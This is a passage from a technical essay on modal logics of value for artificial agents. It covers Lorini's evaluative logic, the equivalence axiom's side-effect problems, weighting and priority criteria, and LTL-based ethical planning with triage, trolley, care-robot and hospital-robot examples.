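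| Every φ-outcome is strictly better than every ψ-outcome | K(φ → [⪯]¬ψ) | Total order |
| Some φ-outcome is strictly better than every ψ-outcome | K̂(φ ∧ [⪯]¬ψ) | Total order |
| Every φ-outcome is at least as good as every ψ-outcome | K(φ → [≺]¬ψ) | Both |
| Some φ-outcome is at least as good as every ψ-outcome | K̂(φ ∧ [≺]¬ψ) | Both |

LEV can express the first two comparisons directly. In the ventilator case, K((¬p ∧ ¬q) → ⟨⪯⟩p) is true, because some outcome in which A lives is at least as good as the outcome in which neither patient lives. K(q → ⟨⪯⟩p) is false, because no outcome in which A lives is at least as good as the outcome in which B lives.

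The requirement of a total order matters in a dilemma. Without it, K(φ → [⪯]¬ψ) means only that no ψ-outcome is at least as good as any φ-outcome, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a separate comparison. For the triage agent, the two outcomes are incomparable, so K(p → [⪯]¬q) and K(q → [⪯]¬p) are both true. If these formulas expressed strict preference, the agent would prefer saving A to saving B and also saving B to saving A. Van Benthem and colleagues prove that no formula of their language expresses any of the last four comparisons unless the order is total.

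Like Naumov and Ovchinnikova's preference operator, the comparison K(ψ → ⟨⪯⟩φ) is trivially true if the agent considers ψ impossible. Requiring K̂ψ as well excludes these cases.

The test also leaves out the bad outcomes of φ. Suppose an operation will either cure a patient or kill them, while medication will leave them disabled. The operation passes the test despite the risk of death, because the cure is better than the only outcome of medication. Shi and Sun (2021), whose proposal the encyclopedia describes, add the condition that every φ-outcome must be at least as good as some ψ-outcome. The operation fails this condition because death is worse than disability. Expressing the condition directly requires an operator that leads from a world to the worlds below it, but LEV has only [⪯], which leads upwards.

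### Strict preference

The modality ⟨≺⟩ is not definable in LEV, even though v is strictly better than w exactly when w ⪯ v holds and v ⪯ w does not. A formula is true or false at a single world, and after ⟨⪯⟩ leads from w to v, nothing in the formula refers back to w. The formula therefore cannot express that w is not at least as good as v.

The ventilator model provides a proof. Suppose the language has no sentences that distinguish the three worlds, so that every basic sentence is false at all of them. The values are still {w1} and {w2}, and w1 and w2 are still strictly better than w0. Now compare this with a second model that has the same two values but contains only w1 and w2. In both models:

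- every basic sentence is false everywhere, and so is id, because no world satisfies both values;
- if φ is true everywhere, so are Kφ and [⪯]φ, and if φ is true nowhere, neither are they;
- Vφ is false for every φ, because the truth set of φ is either empty or contains every world, and neither set is on the list.

Every formula of LEV is therefore either true at every world in both models or false at every world in both. But in the first model some world is strictly better than w0, while in the second no world is strictly better than another. So no formula of LEV can mean "there is a strictly better world".

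The same method shows that LEV cannot express that a best alternative exists. If an agent values "at least k vaccine doses arrive" for every k from 1 upwards, and again no basic sentences distinguish the worlds, then every formula has the same truth value as in the model with w1 and w2. But the vaccine model has no best alternative, whereas w1 and w2 are both best alternatives in their model.

Van Benthem and colleagues make strict betterness a separate operator. Their logic has the S4 axioms for weak betterness, the S5 axioms for an operator meaning "at some world", and distribution for strict betterness. In the notation used here, these axioms link the two kinds of betterness:

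- ⟨≺⟩φ → ⟨⪯⟩φ: a strictly better world is at least as good.
- ⟨⪯⟩⟨≺⟩φ → ⟨≺⟩φ and ⟨≺⟩⟨⪯⟩φ → ⟨≺⟩φ: a weak step and a strict step, in either order, add up to a strict improvement.
- (φ ∧ ⟨⪯⟩ψ) → (⟨≺⟩ψ ∨ ⟨⪯⟩(ψ ∧ ⟨⪯⟩φ)): if a ψ-world is at least as good as the present φ-world, then either some ψ-world is strictly better, or some ψ-world at least as good has a φ-world at least as good as it.

Even this language cannot express that no world is strictly better than itself, so the canonical model may contain groups in which every world is strictly better than every world, including itself. Van Benthem and colleagues remove these groups with a technique called bulldozing. They replace each group with one copy for every integer and arrange the copies in a line so that strict betterness only leads forwards. As in Lorini's proof, the copies make the order satisfy a condition that the language cannot express,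 without changing the truth of any formula.

Adding the strict operator to LEV would therefore make more comparisons expressible, but it would not reveal hidden values, because Lorini's twins also preserve strict betterness. If v is strictly better than w in the quasi-model, then in the evaluative model v is strictly better than w and v's twin is strictly better than w's twin. The only strict improvements between an original and a twin lead from a non-ideal world to an ideal one, and these match strict improvements in the quasi-model.

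A designer can sometimes show that an improvement is strict without the operator. If Vφ ∧ ¬φ ∧ ⟨⪯⟩φ is true at a world, then some φ-world is at least as good. That φ-world satisfies a value that the present world does not, so the present world is not at least as good as it, and the improvement is strict. In LEV, this shows that saving A is strictly better than saving neither patient, but the method works only when a formula expresses the value that distinguishes the two worlds.

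### Auditing an agent by the sentences true of it

Suppose a hospital wants to check whether a triage agent favours patient A. An auditor learns that the agent values saving at least one of patients A and B, but does not value saving A in particular or B in particular. If p means that A is saved and q means that B is saved, then V(p ∨ q) is true, and Vp and Vq are false. On this evidence the agent looks impartial, and the inclusion criterion applied to that one value would make the two rescues equally good.

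The agent may still rank w1 strictly above w2, and w2 strictly above w0. Let {w1, w2} be its only value and w1 its only ideal world. This is a quasi-model, since each step up the ranking keeps every value already satisfied. Lorini's construction gives an evaluative model in which exactly the same sentences are true. In that model, the agent favours A because of values that no formula expresses.

The auditor can detect this by asking about the ranking directly. K(q → ⟨⪯⟩p) is true, so for every outcome that saves B there is one at least as good that saves A, but K(p → ⟨⪯⟩q) is false. These two answers show that the agent favours A, but not why. An audit should therefore compare outcomes as well as ask about values.

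The auditor could explain the ranking if no two outcomes in the information set were twins. If the set is finite and every two worlds in it differ on some formula, then each of its subsets is the truth set of some formula. Three worlds have eight subsets, so the auditor could find all the agent's values by asking eight questions of the form "does the agent value φ?", and the ranking follows from those values by inclusion. In the example, an agent that ranks w1 above w2 needs a value that contains w1 but not w2, either {w1} or {w0, w1}. If it values neither, it is not computing its ranking from its values by inclusion.

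But no formula can express that there are no twins, because adding twins doesn't change whether any formula is true. The auditor has to establish that there are none from the way the agent is built. This is a reason to store values as an explicit list of formulas. *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)* (De Lima, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) gives each agent a base of explicit beliefs and computes from it which states attract or repel the agent. A desire for α is an entry α → good, meaning "if α, the agent gets a reward". The language has an operator △ for the entries themselves, so △(α → good) is true exactly when that entry is in the base.

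Like Lorini's, the completeness proof by de Lima and colleagues uses quasi-models and two copies of each world. Lorini adds sets that no formula describes, whereas de Lima and colleagues add entries built from basic sentences that do not occur in the formulas under study. An auditor who knows only the old vocabulary could miss these entries, but formulas in a larger vocabulary can describe them. De Lima and colleagues also define models in which a fixed vocabulary limits what each base can contain. If that vocabulary is finite, the auditor can check every possible entry.

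## What goes wrong when equivalent states of affairs count as the same value?

Lorini's equivalence axiom, K(φ ↔ ψ) → (Vφ → Vψ), makes an agent value everything it knows to be equivalent to something it values. Combined with the ordinary logic of knowledge, the axiom implies that a rescuer can value a death and that five lives can count as one. These consequences don't change how the agent ranks outcomes, but they make V-formulas a poor guide to what the agent cares about and undermine any rule that counts values.

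### Valuing a side effect

A runaway trolley is heading for five people. A control system can divert it onto a side track, where one person is standing. Let s mean that the five are saved and d that the one person dies. The system knows that there are only two possible outcomes:

| World | What happens | s | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | The trolley stays on course and kills the five | false | false |
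| u1 | The system diverts the trolley, which kills the one | true | true |

The system values saving the five, so Vs is true. K(s ↔ d) is true because s and d are both true at u1 and both false at u0. Vd then follows from the axiom, so the system also values the one person's death.

If the system also values that person's life, its list contains both {u0} and {u1}. It then values the person's death and the person's survival. It also values the five not being saved, because that too is true exactly at u0.

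The same problem arises in the ventilator case once the triage agent rules out hesitating. Its information set shrinks to {w1, w2}, where B is saved exactly when A is not. By the equivalence axiom, an agent that values saving B then also values not saving A. Weakening looked unacceptable partly because it led to this value, but here it follows without weakening.

The axiom applies only if the two sentences are true in exactly the same outcomes. Suppose the system also considers it possible that the diverted trolley derails and kills all six people. Then d is true in an outcome where s is false, so Vd no longer follows, although V(s ∧ d) still does because s and s ∧ d remain equivalent. Whether the system values the death on its own therefore depends on whether it considers a derailment possible, which seems irrelevant to how anyone should regard the death.

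A defender of the axiom can reply that Vφ means "the agent considers φ a valuable state of affairs". In this model the state of affairs is the set {u1}, and "the one person dies" is just another description of it. This reading is coherent, but under it Vd doesn't specify what makes u1 worth bringing about, and sometimes we need to know that.

Suppose one system values only saving the five, and another, built by an enemy of the person on the side track, values only that person's death. Both have the list {u1} and the same model, so exactly the same formulas are true of both. Circumstances then change so that the person might jump clear, which adds a world u3 where all six live. For the first system, "the five are saved" becomes {u1, u3}, and it ranks u3 as high as u1. The second system's value is still {u1}, so it ranks u1 strictly above u3 and is indifferent between everyone surviving and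 the five dying. An auditor who had asked about their values before the change would have received identical answers.

### Values already achieved and values out of reach

Suppose an agent values φ and knows that φ is true. Let ψ be anything else it knows.

1. Kφ and Kψ are both true.
2. Two sentences that are both true are equivalent, and the agent knows this, so K(φ ↔ ψ).
3. From Vφ and the axiom, Vψ.

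After diverting the trolley, the control system knows that the five are safe. If it still values their safety, it must also value that the one person is dead, that the trolley is damaged and that seven is prime. A single satisfied value makes the agent value everything it knows, as necessitation would have.

The same argument works for falsehoods. If an agent values φ and knows that φ is false, then φ is equivalent, throughout its information set, to every other sentence it knows to be false. Lorini's pacifist values peace and knows that peace is unattainable, but also knows that not every human being is at war with every other. Peace and universal war are then both false throughout the information set, so the pacifist values universal war.

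Value realism prevents this only by making the pacifist give up valuing peace. If a designer added the matching rule for achieved values, Kφ → ¬Vφ, the control system would stop valuing the five people's safety as soon as it knew they were safe. An agent under both rules values only what it is still uncertain about, which suits a to-do list better than a list of moral values.

### Five lives as one value

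Let s₁ mean that the first of the five people on the main track is saved, s₂ that the second is saved, and so on to s₅. The trolley kills all five or none of them, so each of these sentences is true only at u1. A designer may have meant to give the system five values, but each is the set {u1}, and a collection of sets contains a given set only once, so the system gets only one. If the system also values the life of the person on the side track, its values are {u1} and {u0}, and each world satisfies one of them.

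This is a serious problem for a variant that Lorini plans to study, in which v is at least as good as w if v satisfies at least as many values. A designer might adopt this rule so that five lives outweigh one, but the rule makes the two outcomes equally good.

It can even favour the smaller group. Suppose a rescue boat can go to a raft or to two swimmers. The five people on the raft will live or die together. If the boat goes to the swimmers, it may reach both or only the first. The agent values each of the seven lives:

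| World | Who is saved | Values satisfied | Number of values | Number of lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | The five on the raft | {x} | 1 | 5 |
| y | Both swimmers | {y, z}, {y} | 2 | 2 |
| z | The first swimmer only | {y, z} | 1 | 1 |

Counting values ranks saving the two swimmers above saving the five people on the raft, and ranks saving one swimmer equal to saving all five. If the raft might break up, so that some passengers could survive without the others, their survivals would no longer all be equivalent and the count would rise. The count therefore depends on which combinations of deaths the agent can rule out as well as on how many people are at risk.

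### Why the ranking survives

None of this affects the inclusion criterion, because the criterion depends only on which sets are on the agent's list. The axiom makes more sentences count as descriptions of those sets, but it adds no new sets.

The same is true if the designer starts from a list of sentences and calls v at least as good as w when every listed sentence true at w is also true at v. Adding d to a list that contains s doesn't change the ordering, because d is true at the same worlds as s, and neither does adding any number of other sentences that coincide with s. A sentence that the agent knows to be true, or knows to be false, has the same truth value at every world the agent considers possible, so it can't distinguish between those worlds.

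The trolley outcomes u0 and u1 are thus incomparable whether the system has one value for the five people or five separate ones. This is a modest success, since five lives would not outweigh one under the inclusion criterion either way.

Most of these problems also make no difference when worlds are compared by how many values they satisfy. An achieved value adds one to every world's total, and an impossible value adds nothing to any. Only merging different values can change which world has the higher total.

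### When a patient is lost

Williams and Marcus consider the agent's guilt appropriate whichever option the agent took. They argue that if guilt is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong, the agent does wrong either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such guilt a form of moral residue.

Opponents reply that the appropriate feeling may be regret, which does not involve believing one has done wrong. The encyclopedia gives Edmund Santurri's example of an army medic who, to save a soldier's life, has to amputate his leg with too little anaesthetic. The medic will intensely regret the pain but rightly believe that the operation was not wrong. W. D. Ross held that someone who breaks a fairly trivial promise to help a person in need should still make it up to the person they promised.

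So both sides need an agent that remembers what it failed to do and for whom. In Lorini's language, the natural formula for such an unmet value is Vφ ∧ K¬φ. Suppose the triage agent has given the ventilator to A, and B has died. A realistic agent then drops the value of saving B, so it has no unmet value to regret.

Without realism, Vq can remain true, but then the formula applies to far too much. The agent knows that "A is not saved" and "B is saved" are both false. Both sentences therefore have the empty set as their truth set, so V¬p is true as well. By the formula, the agent has an unmet value that A should not be saved, and would regret A's survival just as it regrets B's death. If it still values having saved A, which it has achieved, it also values B's not being saved. The agent therefore could not use these formulas to work out which family it owed an explanation.

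Realism is also hard to reconcile with Williams's contrast between moral conflicts and conflicts of belief, because a realistic agent treats its values more like beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he argues in "Consistency and Realism" that rationality requires us to see only conflicts of belief as ultimately eliminable.

### The same problem for intention

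Logicians met the side-effect problem earlier, in work on intention. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, set out to show how an agent can avoid intending every foreseen side effect of what it intends. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate and amend their theory. It rests on the notion of a persistent goal. An agent has φ as a persistent goal if:

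- φ comes true later in every course of events that the agent has chosen;
- the agent believes that φ is not true yet;
- the agent will not give up this choice before it believes that φ has happened or that φ will never happen.

An intention is a persistent goal to have brought something about by one's own action. The agent can choose only among courses of events it believes possible, so a persistent goal cannot be something the agent believes unattainable. It also cannot be something the agent believes is already true.

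This second condition creates a problem for repeated actions. An agent that has just rung an alarm believes it has done so. It therefore cannot at that moment have the goal of having just rung the alarm, and cannot intend to ring it again at once. Creel and colleagues, who take this objection from Munindar Singh, answer it by tying each action to an expected outcome. For example, a lumberjack intends a deeper cut with each stroke, and ringing the alarm again warns whoever is within earshot a moment later.

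In the trolley case, the death meets the definition's first two conditions. The control system has chosen courses of events in which the five are saved, and the one person dies in all of them, so it has chosen the death too. It also believes that the death has not happened yet. If the system came to believe that the person might jump clear, it would keep its choice that the five be saved but drop its choice that the person die, even though the death had neither happened nor become impossible. In that case, the death did not meet the third condition, so it was not a persistent goal.

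But the third condition concerns what actually happens. If the system never comes to believe that the person might jump clear, it keeps its choice until the person is dead. The death then meets all three conditions, and the system is as committed to it as to the rescue. Whether the system had the death as a goal should surely not depend on whether it later heard that the person might jump clear. Creel and colleagues concede that in their version, too, agents escape intending side effects "for the wrong reasons", and that a trace of the problem remains in both theories.

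Still, persistence suggests a better test, which is whether the agent would keep the attitude if the two outcomes were no longer linked. This test also distinguishes the rescuing system from the murderous one. It cannot be applied in Lorini's semantics, because the sets on an agent's list contain only worlds that the agent still considers possible.

### Repairs

#### Neighbourhoods over all worlds

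One solution is to let values include worlds that the agent has ruled out. A modeller would drop constraint C2, which keeps values inside the information set, and make Vφ true when the set of *all* φ-worlds in the model is on the list. Suppose the trolley model includes u3, a world where all six live but which the system has ruled out. Then s is true at u1 and u3, while d is true only at u1, so the system can value saving the five without valuing the death.

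In the ventilator case, suppose the model keeps w3, where both patients live, after the agent has saved A and lost B. Then "B is saved" is true at {w2, w3} and "A is not saved" is true at {w0, w2}. Because these sets differ, the agent can have an unmet value about B without having one about A's survival. Likewise, the pacifist can value peace without valuing universal war, and saving each of the five lives can be a separate value if the model includes outcomes in which only some of the five survive.

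None of this changes the ranking, because a world inside the information set belongs to the larger version of a value if and only if it belongs to the smaller one.

The equivalence axiom no longer holds, but the ordinary rule that logically equivalent sentences express the same value still does. The agent may therefore value saving the five and know that this coincides with pulling a lever, yet not value pulling the lever. This seems a small loss, because the agent can still rationally choose to pull the lever.

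More seriously, the results depend on which impossible-seeming worlds the modeller includes. In a model with only u0 and u1, the repair changes nothing. The repair also cannot distinguish between values that are impossible in every world, so someone who values squaring the circle with ruler and compass, which is mathematically impossible, still counts as valuing every contradiction.

#### Value bases

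A designer can instead store the agent's values as a list of formulas. In de Lima and colleagues' system, an agent's base can contain s → good, the desire that the five be saved, without containing d → good, whatever the agent knows about the trolley. An entry about patient B can stay in the base after B dies without bringing in an entry about A's death, and five entries about five people remain separate.

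Konolige and Pollack had earlier proposed something similar for intentions in *A Representationalist Theory of Intention* (1993). They represented the agent's cognitive state directly instead of using a normal modal operator, and argued that this gave a much simpler model.

However, a base is sensitive to wording. It treats p ∧ q and q ∧ p as different entries, and a rule that counts entries would count "A lives" and "A does not die" as two values. Here we want to merge the two, although merging was a mistake in the case of the five people on the track.

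The problem also returns when one computes general attitudes from the base. De Lima and colleagues call an agent realistically attracted to φ if every φ-state that it believes possible fulfils at least one of its desires. If the control system desires that the five be saved and believes that this happens exactly when the one person dies, it is realistically attracted to the death. Any agent is also both realistically attracted to and realistically repelled by whatever it believes false, because that is true in none of the states it believes possible.

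Their notion of complete attraction is stricter, since it covers every state compatible with what the agents commonly take for granted, including states that this agent has ruled out. If one of these is a state where the person dies and nothing the system desires comes true, the system is not completely attracted to the person's death. This is the same remedy as letting neighbourhoods range over all worlds, and it has the same limit, which is that every agent is completely attracted to every contradiction.

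#### Meanings finer than sets of worlds

Beddor and Goldstein, in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, distinguish attitudes by the question they answer. In their theory, an agent deciding what to do faces a decision problem, which divides a region of possible worlds into cells, one for each course of action under consideration. The agent intends p only if p is true in every world compatible with its intentions and corresponds to some combination of cells.

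Beddor and Goldstein give the example of Carol, who intends to get drunk and foresees a hangover. The cells of her decision problem are the four combinations of buying or not buying alcohol and drinking or not drinking. She intends the purchase but not the hangover, because only "Carol buys alcohol" is a union of these cells. Beddor and Goldstein require decision problems to cover necessary means but not foreseen effects. They give the same analysis of a bomber who attacks a munitions factory and foresees civilian deaths. The doctrine of double effect relies on this contrast between means and foreseen effects.

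Similarly, one could require that an agent values φ only if φ answers the question it uses to evaluate outcomes, such as "Which of these people live?" But to count as an answer, a proposition only has to match a combination of the question's cells within some background region, and Beddor and Goldstein leave open which region to use. One option is the set of worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs. If Carol believes that she will have a hangover exactly if she drinks, the two propositions coincide throughout that region, so the account implies that she intends the hangover after all. To distinguish the two propositions, the region has to include worlds that she has ruled out.

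Beddor and Goldstein themselves raise another difficulty. A *reflective* carouser thinks about the hangover and drinks anyway. Because she deliberates about the hangover, the simple version of the theory implies that she intends it. This difficulty matters even more for an ethical agent, which ought to think about the person on the side track and should not avoid valuing the death merely by ignoring it.

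They suggest keeping only those acts that the agent believes will help cause its desires to be satisfied. That works for Carol, but it is hard to use in a logic of value. It requires an account of causation, which Lorini's logic lacks, and a prior specification of what the agent wants, which is what V was supposed to express.

For an artificial agent, combining the other two repairs looks most promising. The designer stores the values as formulas and treats two formulas as the same value only if they are logically equivalent, whatever the agent currently knows. "A lives" and "A does not die" then count as one value, provided the language defines dying as not living, while the lives of the five people on the track count as five values.

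## How can conflicting values be weighed against each other?

If an agent's values are separate formulas on a list, a designer can count them, order them by priority or give them numerical weights. These methods all rank outcomes that the inclusion criterion leaves unranked. However, counting goes wrong when values are sets of worlds, because five lives can merge into one value.

### Four criteria and three plans

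A care robot has three values: its patient's safety, the patient's privacy, and punctuality. Plan P keeps the patient safe but invades their privacy and makes the robot late. Plan Q respects privacy and is punctual but unsafe. Plan R satisfies only privacy. In the table, the priority criterion ranks safety first, then privacy, then punctuality, and the weights are in the same order.

| Criterion | P | Q | R | Ranking |
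|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | {safety} | {privacy, punctuality} | {privacy} | Q above R; P unranked against both |
| Counting | 1 | 2 | 1 | Q first; P and R tie |
| Priority | Safe | Not safe | Not safe | P, then Q, then R |
| Weights 5, 3, 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | P, then Q, then R |
| Weights 3, 2, 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | Q, then P, then R |

Every criterion ranks Q above R, and only the position of P varies. Safety has the greatest weight in both of the last two rows, yet P ranks above Q in only one of them. Choosing between P and Q therefore requires knowing whether safety outweighs privacy and punctuality *together*, not just that it is the most important value.

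Counting is the same as giving every value an equal weight. The priority criterion also matches a weighting in which each value weighs more than all the later ones combined. The weights 5, 3, 1 have this property, so they produce the same ranking as the priority criterion for every pair of plans.

### What every weighting agrees on

Suppose a weighting gives each value a positive number and scores an outcome by adding up the numbers of the values it satisfies. For a finite list of values, the inclusion criterion makes v at least as good as w exactly when *every* such weighting does. The proof is short:

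1. Suppose v satisfies every value that w satisfies. Then v's score includes every number in w's score, so it is at least as high, whatever the weights.
2. Suppose instead that w satisfies some value X that v does not. If there are n values on the list, give X the weight n and every other value the weight 1.
3. Then w scores at least n, while v scores at most n − 1. This weighting puts w strictly above v, so the weightings do not all make v at least as good.

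Two outcomes are therefore incomparable exactly when some weightings favour the first and others favour the second. This would still hold if values interacted, for example if punctuality added more when the patient is also safe, as long as satisfying one more value never lowers the score.

A fair criticism of the inclusion criterion is that it leaves many pairs of value combinations unranked. If an agent has three values and every combination of them is achievable, inclusion ranks 19 of the 28 pairs of different combinations. With ten values, it ranks only about 11% of the pairs.

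But a list of values contains no information about their weights, and any further ranking would conflict with some weighting of the values. The complaint is stronger when we know something about the weights. Suppose plan T is punctual but satisfies no other value. The inclusion criterion does not rank P above T, because punctuality counts for more than the patient's safety on some weightings, though no designer of a care robot would accept them. Ruling out the unacceptable weightings is a better remedy than choosing a single one. If we require safety to outweigh punctuality, all the remaining weightings rank P above T, while P and Q stay unranked.

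Incomparability also creates a risk for an agent that changes its plans one step at a time. The robot could start with Q, switch to P because P is not worse than Q, and then switch to R because R is not worse than P, even though R is strictly worse than Q. The robot can avoid this by comparing all three plans at once, which rules out R because Q is better, or by remembering which plans it has given up.

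### Salient properties and priorities

Dietrich and List's weighing relation over sets of properties covers all these criteria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only properties that are "motivationally salient" to the agent at the time count. Let M be the set of salient properties, Sₓ the set of properties in M that alternative x has, and ≥ the weighing relation. The agent weakly prefers x to y exactly when Sₓ ≥ Sᵧ.

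If sets are weighed by counting, Sₓ ≥ Sᵧ means that Sₓ has at least as many members as Sᵧ. If they are weighed by inclusion, it means that Sₓ contains every member of Sᵧ. Inclusion can be used only if the weighing relation is allowed to leave some sets unranked.

The weighing relation stays the same when different properties become salient, but the preferences based on it can change. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, the care robot prefers Q to P by 4 to 3. If nobody is waiting for the robot and punctuality stops being salient, it prefers P to Q by 3 to 2.

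Because the framework is this general, it does not determine which weighing relation a designer should choose. Dietrich and List distinguish structural rationality, which requires only consistent preferences, from substantive rationality, which concerns their content. For example, a robot with weights of 1, 1 and 100 has consistent preferences but endangers its patient to arrive on time.

Fenrong Liu and Dick de Jongh start from a *priority base*, a list of properties in order of importance. In the encyclopedia's example, Alice is buying a house and cares first about cost, then quality, then neighbourhood. If two houses are both cheap and of poor quality, she prefers the one in a good neighbourhood. Neighbourhood matters here only because the houses do not differ on the more important properties. She would prefer an affordable house with no other merits to an unaffordable one of high quality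 in a good neighbourhood.

Liu also allows priority *graphs*, in which some properties have no order of importance between them. Under a natural rule for such graphs, y is at least as good as x if, for every property that only x has, there is a more important property that only y has. This rule is the same as the inclusion criterion if the graph contains no priorities, and the same as Alice's method if all the properties form a single line. A graph that only ranks safety above punctuality puts P above T but leaves P and Q unranked, because it does not relate safety to privacy.

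The result about weightings extends to finite graphs. Consider only the weightings in which each value outweighs all the values below it combined. By the rule above, y is at least as good as x exactly when all of these weightings agree that it is:

- If the rule holds, the most important values on which x and y differ all favour y. Each value that favours x lies below one of them, so together they weigh less.
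- If the rule fails, some value favours x and no value above it distinguishes the two. A permitted weighting can make that value heavy enough to put x ahead.

Adding a link to the graph removes some weightings from consideration. It can therefore produce new verdicts, but it never reverses an old one. This lets a designer add priorities one at a time, as people come to agree on them.

### Ethical planning with temporal values

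Whether a robot satisfies a value often depends on the order of events. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) therefore represents values as formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes sequences of states. Fφ means that φ is true now or later, Gφ that it is always true from now on, Xφ that it is true in the next state, and φ U ψ that φ holds until ψ does. LTL can express values such as closing an outside door immediately after opening it if the weather is cold.

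(The printed definition of G lacks a negation. Taken literally, it turns "the robot is never dangerous" into "the robot is always dangerous". Gφ should be ¬(⊤ U ¬φ), meaning that φ never fails.)

The model has one agent in a known environment, where actions have fixed effects. An action theory lists the conditions under which each action makes a basic sentence true or false, and all other sentences keep their truth values. A plan is a finite sequence of actions that produces exactly one history from a given starting state, so the agent can check which of its values that history satisfies.

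A *moral conflict* occurs when no plan of any length satisfies all the agent's values. This definition covers conflicts among three or more values, such as the urgent call and the school play, which Lorini's formula for two values misses. It needs no knowledge operator, because the agent already knows everything relevant about its environment. Grandi and colleagues also distinguish conflicts by their source:

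- Some depend on the starting state, as in the ventilator case, where a second ventilator would remove the conflict.
- A *physical* conflict arises from every starting state, given what the agent's actions can do.
- A *logical* conflict arises whatever the actions can do, as when one value requires a door to be open at some point and another requires it never to be open.

An agent in a conflict can temporarily set some of its values aside. A *contraction* is a subset of the values that some plan can satisfy in full. The values any plan satisfies form a contraction, so the agent needs one that gives up as little as possible. This can mean that no other contraction properly includes it, or that no other contraction has more members. If P, Q and R are the care robot's only plans, {safety} and {privacy, punctuality} both meet the first criterion, but only {privacy, punctuality} meets the second.

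Neither notion distinguishes important values from trivial ones. If a robot must either kill someone or leave a door open, the two options are equally acceptable under both notions. Grandi and colleagues therefore sort values into priority levels. To compare two plans, the agent looks at the first level where they satisfy different values. In the qualitative version, a plan is better if it satisfies every value the other does at that level, and at least one more. If each plan satisfies a value there that the other does not, they are incomparable. The quantitative version compares the number of values satisfied at each level, which makes any two plans comparable.

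#### The hospital robot

The main example also includes desires, which compete with values. A number called the *degree of morality* sets the level at which the agent's desires enter the list, and a higher number gives them lower priority.

A robot delivers blood in a hospital, and someone is blocking its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air-horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. Its first value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. It desires to reach its destination, and to do so without delay.

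| Situation | Degree of morality | Order of priority | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine delivery, far from the theatre | 3 | Danger, annoyance, desires | Asks |
| Urgent delivery, far from the theatre | 2 | Danger, desires, annoyance | Sounds the horn |
| Urgent delivery, near the theatre | 2 | Danger, desires, annoyance | Asks |

With a degree of 1, the robot would put its desires first and sound the horn even near the theatre. Grandi and colleagues recommend restricting this robot to degrees 2 and 3.

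"Degree of morality" is a misleading name for what changes here. The robot sounds its horn because a patient in surgery may need the blood, which is surely a moral reason. It would be clearer to keep the robot's degree of morality fixed and add "patients in surgery receive blood on time" as a value ranked above not annoying people.

#### How hard is it to find the best plan?

Comparing two given plans takes only polynomial time. A program generates the history of each plan, checks every value on it and compares the results level by level. The other tasks are PSPACE-complete. They are among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and no known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time. These tasks are to decide:

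- whether a set of values is in conflict;
- whether a contraction is minimal in the sense of inclusion;
- whether any plan up to a given length is better than the present one.

Ordinary planning with a single goal is already PSPACE-complete, so by this measure adding ranked values makes planning no harder. A robot may still be unable to establish that its plan is the best, but it can quickly explain why the plan is better than a proposed alternative. It only needs to name the values at the first level where the two plans differ. Near the theatre, for example, it can answer that the horn would be dangerous.

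Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their language is better suited to all-or-nothing values than to values that come in degrees. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) uses this distinction to separate norms, which are conditions to fulfil, from values, which are objectives that conduct can promote to different extents. By that standard, all the criteria so far treat values as norms. This matters most at the top priority level. If "never dangerous" comes first, a plan with one slightly dangerous moment ranks below a perfectly safe plan that fails in every other respect. A designer can add thresholds as separate values, such as "no serious danger" at the first level and "no danger at all" further down.

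### When other agents also act

A year later, *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker) extended the model to several agents that share one list of values. If a central planner controls all the agents, a joint plan still produces a single history, and plans are compared as before.

In one example, a childcare robot, Rob, shares out toys between two children, Adam and Beth. Rob's first priority is subsistence, meaning each child has at least one toy at the end. The second is property, which forbids taking a toy from someone else, and the third is equality between the children. With two toys, Rob can satisfy all three values by giving one to each child. With only one toy, no plan satisfies them all. The best Rob can do is give it to one child, say Beth, which respects property and satisfies subsistence for her. If equality came first and subsistence third, Rob would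 do best to keep the toy, leaving both children with nothing.

The priorities determine whether to hand over the toy, but not which child should have it. Subsistence for Adam and subsistence for Beth are separate values at the same level, like saving A and saving B in the ventilator case. The two plans are therefore incomparable in the qualitative version and equally good in the quantitative one.

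If the agents plan separately, one agent's plan is compatible with many histories. An optimistic agent compares plans by their best possible histories, and a pessimistic agent by their worst. Either method can fail to distinguish plans that plainly differ:

- Several agents want someone to empty a bin. An optimist sees no difference between emptying it and doing nothing, because in the best case another agent empties it.
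- Rob starts with all the toys. A pessimist finds all his plans equally bad, because Adam could block every move Rob makes while Beth moves the toys in a way that violates as many values as possible.

Grandi and colleagues suggest also considering the blame an agent might incur. An agent is *passively* blameworthy for a violation if it could have prevented the violation, given what the others did. It is *actively* blameworthy if its plan guaranteed an avoidable violation, whatever the others did. An agent risks passive blame by leaving the bin alone, but not by emptying it. Rob is actively blameworthy for violating property if he takes a toy from a child, but he is not to blame if he takes none, even if someone else does.

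They do not specify how to combine these judgements into a ranking of plans. Detecting either kind of blameworthiness is PSPACE-complete, and so is comparing two individual plans optimistically or pessimistically. So even comparing two plans, which was easy for a single agent, becomes computationally hard when an agent must allow for the others' choices.

Grandi and colleagues rank values by priority instead of weighting them, to guarantee that no number of lesser values, such as politeness, can override an important one, such as safety. Fixed weights cannot guarantee this because enough lesser values can add up to more than the important one. If safety weighs 5 and each rule of politeness weighs 1, six rules of politeness outweigh safety. But the guarantee covers only conflicts between values at different priority levels. In the quantitative version, if a designer carelessly puts two minor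 values at the top level alongside a patient's safety, together they outweigh it.

### Settling conflicts by argument

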